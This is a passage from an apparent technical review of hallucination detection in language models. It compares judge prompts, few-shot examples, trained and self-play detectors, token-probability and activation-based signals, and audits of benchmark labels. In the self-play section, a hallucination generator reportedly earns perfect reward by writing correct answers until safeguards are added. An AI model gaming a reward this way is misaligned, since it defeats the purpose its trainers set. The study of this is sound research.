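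Llama-3-8B was the exception. With the factual prompt, it missed 85 of the 134 hallucinations in its own answers, up from 36, and its kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.30. Agreement also fell on Mistral-7B's answers, where it missed 117 of 153 hallucinations, so bias toward its own answers can't fully explain the drop. The model could follow the rule in easy cases, since it had passed a check on six of them, including a correct answer with a true addition. It may have missed more hallucinations because the factual prompt requires the judge to determine whether an added detail is true. A small model often lacks the information to do this, and Llama-3-8B seems to have accepted details it couldn't refute.

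### Separating the definition from the layout

The factual prompt was also longer and better organized than the faithfulness prompt. It had numbered rules and a decision tree of five questions, and either could have caused the improvement. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote two more prompts, a structured one for faithfulness and a short one for factual correctness, and had GPT-5-mini judge all 900 answers with each of the four prompts. F1 in the table is calculated from the error counts, and flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.62.

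| Prompt | Kappa | False alarms (499 correct answers) | Misses (401 hallucinated answers) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, short | 0.41 | 266 | 13 | 0.74 |
| Faithfulness, structured | 0.31 | 317 | 15 | 0.70 |
| Factual, short | 0.71 | 60 | 67 | 0.84 |
| Factual, structured | 0.74 | 56 | 60 | 0.85 |

The definition accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Changing the definition but not the layout changed about 30% of the verdicts with short prompts and 34% with structured ones. Adding structure to the factual prompt changed only 4%, and the gain in kappa was small enough to be chance. Adding structure to the faithfulness prompt made agreement worse. This may be because one step of the decision tree tells the judge to look for unsupported additions even after it has found that the answer matches the reference.

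"Definition" covers two changes here. The factual prompts permitted true additions, and they also dropped the ban on outside knowledge, so the judge could check those additions partly from memory. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed to the gain.

An even longer factual prompt, which added a rule for references that are themselves non-answers (such as "I have no comment"), did not consistently outperform the five-question version.

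Small differences between prompts are also hard to distinguish from variation between runs. GPT-5-mini judged the 900 answers twice with each of the original two prompts, once in the main experiment and once in this one. On Llama-3-8B's answers, its kappa with the structured factual prompt was 0.76 the first time and 0.81 the second. A gap of 0.05 between two prompts that were each run only once could therefore easily be noise.

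### Removing extra detail from the answers

If true additions cause the false alarms, removing them should help even when the prompt stays the same. Valjakka and colleagues took 140 answers that both annotators had labelled as correct. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shortened each one by deleting words, without adding or reordering any. People checked that each shortened version kept the core answer and rejected two, which left 138. The average length fell from 48 words to 16.

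GPT-5-mini then judged both versions with the short faithfulness prompt. It wrongly flagged 52.9% of the full answers and 23.2% of the trimmed ones. Forty-five answers went from flagged to passed, and only four went the other way. The full version of one of the 45 correctly named Melbourne as the city on the River Yarra and added that it is the capital of Victoria. The reference answer was just "Melbourne".

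Additions therefore caused more than half of these false alarms. They may also have caused some of the rest, because the people checking the cuts did not have to confirm that every addition was gone. Trimming isn't a good way to improve detection in practice, though, because it would also delete false additions, such as a wrong founding date for Paris, and make a hallucinated answer appear correct.

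Longer answers were harder to judge even with the factual prompt. The three judges closest to the main annotator disagreed with that person on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A longer answer contains more claims, and one bad claim is enough to change the label. The same judges disagreed with the main annotator on 20% to 23% of another 258 answers, which had hit a length limit and stopped mid-text. Most of these cut-off answers came from TruthfulQA, so the type of question may explain part of the difference. The two human annotators also agreed somewhat less on the cut-off answers (kappa 0.75) than on complete ones (0.83).

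These results come from short references and answers written by small models. A judge given a full article as its source is much less likely to flag a true statement as absent, so the choice of definition would probably matter less.

### Solved examples and automatic rewriting

A few solved examples can show a judge what counts as a hallucination without stating a rule. Chen and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet by adding to their zero-shot prompt three examples picked at random from validation items that the judge had got wrong. They then ran this prompt through Anthropic's tool for improving prompts and tested the result as a third version. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from the published scores.

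| Test set | F1, zero-shot | F1, examples | F1, rewritten | False alarms, zero-shot | False alarms, examples | False alarms, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.843 | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| RAGTruth, questions only | 0.617 | 0.628 | 0.538 | 21% | 20% | 36% |
| Dolly | 0.651 | 0.646 | 0.645 | 27% | 43% | 50% |
| TRIVIA+ | 0.694 | 0.692 | 0.670 | 29% | 32% | 34% |

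The examples made almost no difference to F1 on any set. The rewritten prompt raised F1 slightly on HaluEval, where the errors were inserted, but lowered it on all three sets of natural errors.

The judge's behavior changed more than the F1 scores show. Both new prompts raised recall on all four sets, and in most cases they also raised the false-alarm rate. On Dolly, the rewritten prompt raised recall from 66% to 79% and nearly doubled the false-alarm rate. F1 moved by only 0.006, but balanced accuracy fell from 69% to 65%.

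Wrong labels in the examples didn't seem to matter much either. When Chen and colleagues drew the TRIVIA+ examples from data with 15% of the labels wrong, F1 stayed between 0.685 and 0.692. But this is a weak test, because with only three examples, there is a 61% chance that all the labels are correct.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found the opposite. They tested 12 models on 1,590 claims from 14 datasets, after correcting labels they judged wrong and removing claims they judged ambiguous. Adding nine examples they had written to the prompt raised macro-F1 for all but one model, and OpenAI's o1 with examples scored highest. They suspect that examples help because fact-checking has many edge cases that are hard to cover in a zero-shot instruction.

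That explanation could also account for Chen and colleagues' result. Their hand-tuned zero-shot prompt already covered cases such as inferences and filler, so three examples may have added little. Seo and colleagues took their zero-shot instruction from an existing fact-checking system. Their examples were also written to teach the task, while Chen and colleagues' were random mistakes, some of which may have been odd cases or labelling errors. Because Seo and colleagues had corrected the labels themselves, their examples may also have shown the model how they judged borderline cases. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered.

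Examples are therefore worth trying on labelled data for a particular judge, but someone without labelled data can't assume that they will help.

### Labelled summaries of the same article

Tamber and colleagues got a much larger gain from examples with their FaithJudge method. FaithBench, the set of hard-to-judge summaries, includes summaries of each article by ten models. To judge one summary, FaithJudge puts the other nine in the prompt with their human annotations, which mark the unsupported passages and how serious each one is. The table compares FaithJudge's balanced accuracy with the lowest and highest that the same judge reached with three zero-shot prompts.

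| Judge | Lowest zero-shot | Highest zero-shot | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 63.3% | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.8% | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.2% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.6% | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.3% | 60.9% | 60.8% |

With o3-mini-high as the judge, FaithJudge caught 81% of the clear hallucinations and wrongly flagged 13% of the clean summaries. Adding more annotated summaries to the prompt raised recall and slightly increased false alarms. Only Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing over its best zero-shot prompt, perhaps because it couldn't use such a long, detailed prompt.

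FaithJudge has an easier task than a zero-shot judge, which has to work out for itself which statements the article does not support. In FaithJudge, people have already marked the errors in other models' summaries of the same article, and models often make mistakes about the same passage. Suppose one labelled summary puts the song "Hourglass" on the album of the same name, with a note that this is an error. If the new summary makes the same claim, the judge only has to notice the match.

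The 84% therefore doesn't estimate how well o3-mini-high would do on an unfamiliar document, where no such labels exist. FaithJudge is useful for ranking new generators on a fixed set of articles, since people need to annotate each article only once. Tamber and colleagues built it for a public leaderboard.

Some of the gain may come from learning the annotators' standards, which would also help on other articles. One way to measure that part would be to use labelled summaries of different articles in the prompt. On RAGTruth, where the prompt included labelled responses by other models to the same task, FaithJudge raised o3-mini-high's balanced accuracy from 82% to 85% on questions, from 80% to 85% on news summaries and from 75% to 85% on business descriptions. The gain on business descriptions might be the largest because many of their errors are plausible additions, and the examples show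 which additions the annotators counted as errors.

Putting labelled examples in the prompt didn't resolve the borderline cases in FaithBench. FaithJudge, which uses such examples, flagged 34 of the 84 summaries labelled benign and 38 of the 67 labelled questionable.

### Step-by-step reasoning and splitting into claims

Tamber and colleagues' zero-shot tests are also relevant to the common advice to have the judge reason before answering and to check claims one at a time. The first of their three prompts has the judge reason step by step about the whole summary. The second also covers the whole summary but requires the answer in JSON, a structured data format. For the third, Llama-3.3-70B splits the summary into separate claims, and the judge then checks the list.

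The table averages each judge's balanced accuracy over the three test sets other than FaithBench. Including FaithBench would bias the comparison against the step-by-step prompt, because GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 used that prompt when they helped select the benchmark's articles.

| Judge | Whole summary, JSON | Whole summary, step by step | Separate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.2% | 82.4% | 75.6% |
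| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.5% | 81.0% | 73.0% |
| o3-mini-high | 77.0% | 80.5% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.7% | 69.8% | 67.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.9% | 60.5% | 70.3% |

All six judges scored 1 to 10 points higher with the step-by-step prompt than with the JSON prompt. This fits the idea that reasoning helps, but the prompts also differ in wording and output format. Even o3-mini-high, which reasons before answering regardless of the prompt, gained 3.4 points, so something other than the instruction to reason probably contributed. Chen and colleagues' prompt also tells the judge to think step by step, but they don't report a version without that instruction.

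The choice of prompt can also change which judge looks best. Qwen2.5-72B was well behind Llama-3.3-70B with the JSON prompt but ahead of it with the step-by-step prompt. On meeting summaries alone, Qwen2.5-72B scored 69% with the JSON prompt and 83% with the step-by-step prompt. A leaderboard that uses the same prompt for every model partly measures how well that prompt suits each one.

Splitting summaries into claims lowered the scores of five of the six judges compared with the step-by-step prompt, probably because each extra claim is another chance for a false alarm. On RAGTruth's news summaries, GPT-4o's published scores imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 43% of the supported summaries when it checked claims separately, and roughly 15% when it reasoned about the whole summary. Checking claims separately did catch more of the hallucinated summaries, about 94% compared with 86%.

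Llama-3.1-8B was the exception, gaining almost 10 points from splitting. Short claims may be easier for a weak judge to check than a whole summary, but part of the gain may also come from the much larger model that did the splitting.

The prompts changed along with the splitting, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of splitting. Tamber and colleagues did isolate it, by running seven trained detectors both with and without splitting. Splitting raised balanced accuracy, averaged over all four test sets, for four detectors and lowered it for the other three, with changes from a gain of 6.9 points to a loss of 2.3. Bespoke-MiniCheck, the most accurate of the seven, was one of the three that did worse. In the earlier *MiniCheck* study, splitting single sentences into parts for GPT-4 to check made almost no difference. With a strong judge, splitting may mainly help to show where an error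 is, while causing more false alarms.

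## Comparisons with trained detectors and internal signals

Instead of prompting a model for a verdict, researchers can train a model on labelled examples or compute a suspicion score from its token probabilities, its repeated answers or its internal activations. If one of these methods detects hallucinations better than a zero-shot prompt does with the same model, the zero-shot score was only a lower bound on the model's ability. But labelled examples can also teach a model something new, such as how a group of annotators treats borderline cases, so the improvement may overstate what the model could already do.

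### Training on human labels

In 2024, Niu and colleagues found that a model trained on RAGTruth's labels detected hallucinations better than prompted GPT-4. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with newer models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on RAGTruth to list the unsupported passages in a response, and counted the response as hallucinated if the model listed any. The table gives F1 on the three tasks.

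| Detector | Questions | News summaries | Business descriptions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no reasoning | 0.476 | 0.682 | 0.828 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0.623 | 0.746 | 0.866 | 0.745 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 0.530 | 0.694 | 0.864 | 0.696 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 0.753 | 0.699 | 0.915 | 0.789 |
| Flag everything | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.49 |

The trained model had the highest average, although GPT-4o with reasoning did better on summaries. The published scores imply that, over the three tasks together, GPT-4o with reasoning caught about 86% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged about 17% of the supported ones. The trained model caught about 83% and wrongly flagged 8%. Its advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms, and it may have learned to do so from what RAGTruth's annotators left unmarked. The trained model's balanced accuracy, about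 88%, is higher than the 83% that gpt-6-sol reached zero-shot on nearly the same responses in October 2026. Yang and colleagues give no score for Qwen2.5-7B before training, so it's unclear how much the training helped.

Chen and colleagues got a more mixed result when they trained Mistral-7B and compared it with their zero-shot judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The detection and false-alarm rates are calculated from the published scores.

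| Test set | Detector | F1 | Hallucinated answers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, questions only | Mistral-7B, trained | 0.671 | 70% | 9% |
| RAGTruth, questions only | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, zero-shot | 0.617 | 86% | 21% |
| TRIVIA+ | Mistral-7B, trained | 0.663 | 77% | 30% |
| TRIVIA+ | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, zero-shot | 0.694 | 82% | 29% |

On RAGTruth, the trained model had a higher F1, helped by a cut-off tuned on the test set, but a slightly lower balanced accuracy (0.81 compared with 0.825). On TRIVIA+, the zero-shot judge did better on both measures. These results show which detector a person should use, but not how training affects a given model, because the two detectors are different models and Claude is probably much larger.

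The trained model was also more fragile. For TRIVIA+ sources longer than 5,000 characters, its F1 was 0.504, only a little above the 0.44 for flagging everything, while the zero-shot judge still reached 0.621. When Chen and colleagues made 15% of the training labels wrong, its F1 on the whole set fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.638. It did about as well, at 0.643, when a language model supplied the training labels instead of people. In that case, at least, human labels added little to what a prompted judge could supply. (On HaluEval, with its inserted errors, the same kind of training gave the F1 of 0.996 described earlier.)

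### Training on generated examples

Developers who want a detector for many kinds of text can't collect human labels for all of them, so they often have language models write the training examples. *MiniCheck* introduced two ways to generate examples that make it hard for a detector to rely on surface cues.

The first method starts with a human-written claim. GPT-3.5 splits it into single facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. For "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890", these could be "The Forth Bridge opened a year after the Eiffel Tower" and "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889". GPT-4 then writes a document containing all the sentences, and the claim paired with this document is a supported example. To make an unsupported one, GPT-4 rewrites the document without one of the sentences. The researchers keep this version only if GPT-4 confirms that the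 fact doesn't follow from the other sentence in the pair and the claim's other facts.

The second method starts with a real document. GPT-4 summarizes each third of it in a sentence. The researchers then delete the document's sentences one at a time, and after each deletion a model checks whether the remaining text still supports every fact in the summary. Both methods can pair the same claim with two nearly identical documents, only one of which supports it. A detector therefore can't rely on the claim's wording, as it could with HaluEval's wrong answers.

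*MiniCheck* trained Flan-T5, a model with 770 million parameters, on 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from an existing set of difficult entailment problems. With a fixed cut-off and no tuning on the test datasets, the model averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 in 2024. Checking all 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with the trained model and $107 with GPT-4. The same base model scored only 61.4% when trained on 163,000 entailment problems and no generated examples, so the kind of training data mattered much more than the amount.

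Bergeron and colleagues trained their detector, HalluGuard, to write a justification as well as a verdict. They began with 86,024 web pages. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote each page in one of 18 styles and then wrote a claim about it. Half of the claims were supported by the page, a quarter contradicted it and a quarter added something to it. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B then judged every claim and explained their verdicts. For each claim, Bergeron and colleagues paired the larger model's response, as the good one, with the smaller model's, as the bad one. They dropped the pair if Qwen3-32B's verdict differed from the intended label, or if either of two other models did not rate its response higher. They trained Qwen3-4B on the remaining 75,360 pairs to make the good responses more likely and the bad ones less likely.

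Bergeron and colleagues also ran the untrained Qwen3-4B with the same prompt, which makes the effect of training unusually easy to isolate. Training raised the model's average balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact from 73.8% to 75.7%. Nearly all of the gain came from two of the 11 datasets, WiCE (up 11.2 points) and ClaimVerify (up 8.8). On the other nine, the average change was about 0.1 points, and accuracy fell on five of them. The untrained Qwen3-32B, which had written the good responses, scored 77.6%, so training Qwen3-4B on 75,000 examples helped less than switching to the larger model.

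Neither detector was trained on the datasets in LLM-AggreFact, so these scores measure performance on unfamiliar material. They suggest that training on generated examples can make a small model perform nearly as well as a much larger prompted one. A recent small model seems to gain less from this training because it already detects hallucinations fairly well without it.

### Training against a generator that adapts

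A detector soon learns to catch the errors in a fixed set of generated examples, and further training on them does little good. Yang and colleagues therefore trained the generator as well. It starts as a copy of the same base model as the detector, receives a question and a document, and writes a hallucinated answer. The detector then judges that answer ten times. If $a$ is the share of those attempts in which it catches the hallucination, the generator's reward is

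$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a=0\\ 1-a & \text{if } a>0\end{cases}$$

An answer that the detector catches three times in ten earns 0.7, and one that it catches nine times in ten earns 0.1. An answer that it never catches earns 0, because the detector probably couldn't learn from it.

Under this rule, the generator could most easily avoid detection by writing a correct answer. Yang and colleagues therefore rewarded a response only if it lacked the known correct answer or contained a name found in neither the question nor the document. They also penalized refusals and empty answers. Without the first of these safeguards, the generator received a perfect reward, but none of the ten answers they checked by hand was hallucinated. With all the safeguards, nine of ten were hallucinated.

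The detector then trains on the new hallucinations, mixed with faithful answers, and the cycle repeats. One round raised the average F1 of the trained Qwen2.5-7B on RAGTruth from 0.789 to 0.805. In a harder version, the detector had to write out its reasoning without examples of good reasoning from a stronger model. Its F1 rose from 0.674 to 0.743 over three rounds, practically the same as GPT-4o with reasoning. This version still relied on RAGTruth's human labels, which Yang and colleagues had used to select the reasoning it started from.

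Another experiment tested whether the gains came from the adapting generator. On a version of LLM-AggreFact with corrected labels, a detector based on Qwen3-4B improved from a macro-F1 of 0.825 to 0.844 after two rounds with the adapting generator. With a fixed generator and the same amount of training, it reached 0.833 and then fell to 0.736. GPT-5.2, which had no such training, scored 0.861 on the same set, and FaithLens, a specialized 8-billion-parameter detector, scored 0.864. The best small trained detectors and strong prompted models therefore performed about equally well.

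### Token probabilities

A model that is making something up often gives a low probability to the words it chooses. Perplexity, the usual summary of these probabilities, averages over the whole response, so a single invented date can go undetected among hundreds of high-probability words. Using only the least probable token avoids this but flags any rare name. *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compromises between the two by scoring a response on its least confident span of tokens.

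The method averages the token probabilities $p_i$ within each word, averages the results for each pair of neighbouring words, and keeps the lowest pair. With $G_k$ as the tokens of word $k$,

$$q_k=\frac{1}{|G_k|}\sum_{i\in G_k}p_i,\qquad R=-\log\,\min_k\frac{q_k+q_{k+1}}{2}$$

Suppose the words in "opened in March 1910" have confidences of 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.2. The pairs average 0.925, 0.875 and 0.5, so the suspicion score is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. The method is also zero-shot because it needs no labels or training, but it requires a model whose probabilities are accessible.

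Its average AUROC was about 0.79 across four models and four question-answering datasets. On 899 RAGTruth responses with human labels, it fell to 0.587, compared with 0.473 for perplexity and 0.428 for the least probable token. The labels may explain part of this drop. For the question-answering datasets, Qiao and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was similar enough to a short reference answer. A long answer is more likely to fail that test even if it is true, and it also contains more word pairs, which tends to lower the minimum, so the method may have been partly detecting length. A simpler reason is that a model can be confident in a statement that the source doesn't support, especially if the statement is true.

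Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, trained a detector on the whole sequence of token probabilities. A language model such as Llama 3.1 8B reads a finished response, and the researchers record the probabilities of 20 candidate tokens at every position, including the one used. They add five summary figures, such as how evenly the probability is spread over the alternatives. A small recurrent network with about 5 million parameters processes these numbers in order, both forwards and backwards, and estimates the chance that the response is hallucinated. It does not receive the words. The order of the numbers matters a great deal, since the best classifier using only averages over the response had a macro-F1 of 0.43, compared with 0.67 for the full method.

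Shapiro and colleagues trained the detector on about 60,000 labelled responses and tested it on ten groups of tasks, six of which were not in the training data. As a control, they trained a text classifier on the same labels, using the words but not the probabilities.

| Detector | Macro-F1, all responses | Macro-F1, average of ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| HALT, Llama 3.1 8B probabilities | 0.670 | 0.630 |
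| HALT, Qwen2.5-7B probabilities | 0.627 | 0.556 |
| Text classifier, same training labels | 0.619 | 0.559 |

Shapiro and colleagues conclude that the probabilities carry information that the text classifier can't get from the words. The Llama version's results support this, since its largest advantages over the classifier were on tasks that neither detector had trained on. The Qwen version's results give much weaker support, because it did no better than the classifier on average. It had received less tuning, which may account for some of the difference.

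The detector also transfers poorly between models. When Shapiro and colleagues tested the Llama version on probabilities from Qwen, its macro-F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.54, not far above the 0.507 they report for weighted random guessing. Response length doesn't seem to explain the detector's results, since length alone had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for the detector.

### Agreement among repeated answers

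SelfCheckGPT works without access to the model's probabilities by looking for disagreement among repeated answers. The answers can vary because the model chooses its words with some randomness, and a second program checks whether each new answer supports or contradicts the original. If a model gives five different dates for a person's birthday, it probably hasn't learned the date, though it may have if all five match.

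Agreement between answers shows only that an answer is stable, so a confidently repeated error may go undetected, as Qiao and colleagues note. The method is also better for checking factual correctness than faithfulness to the source, since a true detail from the model's memory can appear in every answer without being in the source.

Chen and colleagues tested an unusual form of the method, in which the three new answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a small GPT-4 model, not from the model that wrote the answer being checked. This measures whether a second model would give a similar answer. With Claude, its F1 was 0.869 on HaluEval, higher than the zero-shot judge's 0.825, but 0.675 on TRIVIA+, slightly below the judge's 0.694. On RAGTruth, it flagged nearly everything.

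### Classifiers on internal activations

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these activations while the model reads supported and hallucinated answers, then train a classifier on them to tell the two kinds of answer apart. Training the classifier doesn't change the language model, which doesn't have to be the one that wrote the answers.

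Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, used seven models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters to read each answer. They measured, among other things, how much attention every part of the network gave to the source, how evenly it spread that attention, and how strongly each layer responded. They then trained classifiers on these measurements and tested the classifiers on RAGTruth.

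| Reader | Parameters | RAGTruth AUROC | RAGTruth F1 | Balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5B | 0.825 | 0.706 | 67.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 0.819 | 0.692 | 68.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2B | 0.814 | 0.679 | 67.8% |
| LLaMA-3-3B | 3B | 0.824 | 0.701 | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 0.835 | 0.717 | 69.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 8B | 0.819 | 0.687 | 68.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9B | 0.837 | 0.713 | 69.9% |

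The AUROC varied by only 2.3 points over an eighteen-fold range of model size. By contrast, the zero-shot verdicts of models with fewer than about 2 billion parameters were no better than chance in the tests described earlier. One interpretation is that even a tiny model contains information about whether an answer matches its source but can't use it to give a correct verdict. Another is that detection depends mostly on the classifier, so it hardly matters which model supplies the numbers.

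The design makes it hard to choose between them. The classifier's inputs also include the score of a separate trained hallucination detector, the length of the answer relative to the source, and the overlap in wording. None of these comes from the reader's activations, and all would be nearly the same for every reader. Singh and colleagues report that the attention measurements account for over 88% of the importance in one of their classifiers. But by their description of the inputs, those measurements also make up roughly 85% to 96% of the features, so the figure is weak evidence of how useful each one is. A test using only the three outside features would have been more informative.

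The train-test split may also be a problem. RAGTruth has six responses to each source, and Singh and colleagues describe a split stratified by label but don't say whether they grouped responses by source. If they didn't, the classifier may have trained on other responses to the test documents.

Some activation methods also have trouble with long documents. ReDeEP compares how much a model draws on the source with how much it draws on its stored knowledge. Chen and colleagues measured its F1 at 0.61 to 0.63 on RAGTruth and about 0.53 on TRIVIA+, where flagging every answer gives 0.52. ReDeEP couldn't process 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ answers because the sources were too long.

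### Different signals from the same model

Most of these studies use different models, responses and labels, so their scores don't show which signal is best. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on the same responses. Four models responded to 17 datasets covering questions, summaries, mathematics, code and other tasks, and GPT-4o mini labelled the responses using reference answers. The detectors scored each response using signals from the model that wrote it.

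The table gives the average AUROC on the question-answering datasets for seven detectors. Stated confidence is a number the model writes. In self-evaluation, the model considers whether its answer is true or false, and the score is the probability it gives to "False". SAPLMA is a classifier trained on labeled activations. MIND also uses activations but is designed to train without human labels. CCS searches the activations, also without labels, for a direction that separates a statement from its opposite.

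| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| CCS | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| MIND | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

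Stated confidence was a poor signal for all four models. Across all tasks, its AUROC for Llama-3.2-3B was 0.58, versus 0.68 to 0.69 for three methods that compare repeated answers and 0.75 for MIND. On tool use, mathematics and summaries, this model's stated confidence performed close to chance.

Access to activations didn't guarantee a better detector. For Llama-3.2-3B, the eight activation methods averaged 0.659 over all tasks, the five probability methods 0.665 and the four text-only methods 0.661. The best activation methods were well ahead of the rest, and CCS was among the worst detectors of any kind. Li and colleagues also found that no type of detector was best for every task and model. Self-evaluation, for example, had an AUROC of 0.73 on RAGTruth with Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.54 with Qwen3-14B.

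### Information that doesn't reach the verdict

Researchers often infer from such results that models contain more information about whether their answers are correct than their verdicts reflect. In OpenHalDet, the cleanest evidence for this is the comparison between self-evaluation and stated confidence, because both signals come from the same model and neither uses labels. Self-evaluation was better by 3 to 15 points. The prompts may explain some of that gap, and a model that writes "90%" after most of its answers produces many ties, which limit the AUROC of stated confidence. But the number evidently omits at least some of what the model computes about its answer.

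SAPLMA's results are harder to interpret. It beat self-evaluation by about 9 points with Llama-3.1-8B, 8 with Llama-3.2-3B and 4 with Qwen3-8B, but by only 0.1 with Qwen3-14B. Li and colleagues trained it on 60% of each dataset and tested it on another part of the same dataset. The classifier could therefore learn which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, which would raise its score even if the activations contained no judgement about the particular answer. CCS did poorly, which fits this explanation because it has no labels to learn from. But MIND's good results suggest the explanation is incomplete, since its design doesn't depend on human labels.

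Singh and colleagues' classifiers fell to between 67% and 70% balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, which was not in their training data. This was 5 to 8 points below the small MiniCheck model. Six to nine of the classifiers' 19 signals reversed direction, so values that had indicated a hallucination in the training data now indicated a supported claim. The researchers attribute the reversals mostly to length, because they had cut the training sources to 1,200 characters and the new ones averaged about 3,000. They expect retraining on longer sources to close most of the gap.

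On the same ten datasets, Llama-3.1-8B averages about 70% when prompted for a verdict, while the classifier that reads LLaMA-3-8B's activations reached 68.6%. At that model size, training the classifier gave no visible advantage on new data. The classifier that reads the activations of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 67.8%, far better than models that small do when prompted for a verdict. The classifier also receives a separate detector's score, which may explain part of this result, since that score was one of the few signals that stayed reliable on new data.

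## Audits of labels made by people and by models

When a judge disagrees with a human label, its F1 score falls, even if the label is wrong. Suppose 35% of the answers in a test set are hallucinated and a random 10% of the labels are wrong. A judge that made no mistakes would have an F1 of only 0.86.

### How far annotators agree

TRIVIA+'s annotators were right 77% of the time alone and 89% of the time when two agreed. With only two possible labels and independent errors, two who agreed would have been right about 92% of the time. The difference suggests that the annotators shared some of their errors, which extra votes don't remove.

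Chen and colleagues gathered the votes in two rounds. In the first, which covered a third of the data, two people labelled each item. If they disagreed, two more people voted, and if there was still no clear majority, another two did. The researchers then removed several weak annotators, whom they identified with a statistical model that estimates each person's accuracy from the pattern of agreement. In the second round, they collected three votes on each remaining item. For items with three independent votes, Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was 0.46, lower than the 0.59 for AuthenHallu, where annotators had no long article to read.

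An example from the annotators' guidelines shows how easy it is to mislabel an answer. The answer states that the US water polo team scored on three of its five extra-player attempts. The article breaks off after "scoring on 3" and never gives the number of attempts, so the expected label is "not mentioned". But the article also reports that the US won 5–4, and an annotator who was skimming could see a 3 and a 5 and accept the answer.

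### Relabelling old benchmarks

Seo and colleagues checked 1,749 claims from 14 public datasets, 11 of them from LLM-AggreFact. To avoid rereading every claim, they had four language models judge each one and explain their verdicts. They kept the 344 claims where a model disagreed with the human label and three further model checks found its explanation complete, coherent and sound. Two of the researchers then read each of these claims along with the model's explanation, which took about four minutes per claim.

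The researchers decided that the human label was wrong for 117 claims and debatable for 159, and that the model was wrong for the other 68. Of the full 1,749 claims, 6.7% were mislabelled and 9.1% were ambiguous, about 16% in total. The researchers warn against applying this figure to the original datasets, because they had already discarded about 42% of the claims they collected as impossible to verify as written. One such claim was "This is not considered overpopulation", where it is unclear what "this" refers to.

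The two readers also agreed with each other on only 52.4% of the claims at first, and many of the rest needed a second look. In one ambiguous case, a model treated "Red Devils" and "United" as names for the same football club, which is correct but requires knowledge that an annotator might not have. Other ambiguous cases depended on whether 1,000.3 could be reported as 1,000.

The corrections reduced the number of claims labelled unsupported from 869 to 693 and raised the number labelled supported from 872 to 897. In ExpertQA, at least 21 of the 50 "unsupported" labels were wrong or debatable. This probably partly explains why no general-purpose judge in the earlier comparison scored above 61% on that dataset.

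The table shows zero-shot macro-F1 before and after the corrections for seven of the nine detectors that Seo and colleagues ranked. The last column covers only the ambiguous claims, scored against their original labels.

| Detector | Original labels | Rank | Corrected labels | Rank | Ambiguous claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.760 | 1 | 0.860 | 1 | 0.267 |
| MiniCheck-7B (trained) | 0.734 | 2 | 0.812 | 5 | 0.309 |
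| o1 | 0.727 | 3 | 0.854 | 2 | 0.094 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained to reason | 0.708 | 4 | 0.829 | 3 | 0.087 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trained to reason | 0.697 | 5 | 0.817 | 4 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.689 | 6 | 0.812 | 6 | 0.075 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.590 | 9 | 0.672 | 9 | 0.135 |

Every score rose by at least 0.07. MiniCheck-7B, the only trained detector, fell from second place to fifth. It had narrowly led o1 but now trailed it by 0.042. Someone choosing a detector based on the original labels might have picked MiniCheck-7B over three models that now score higher.

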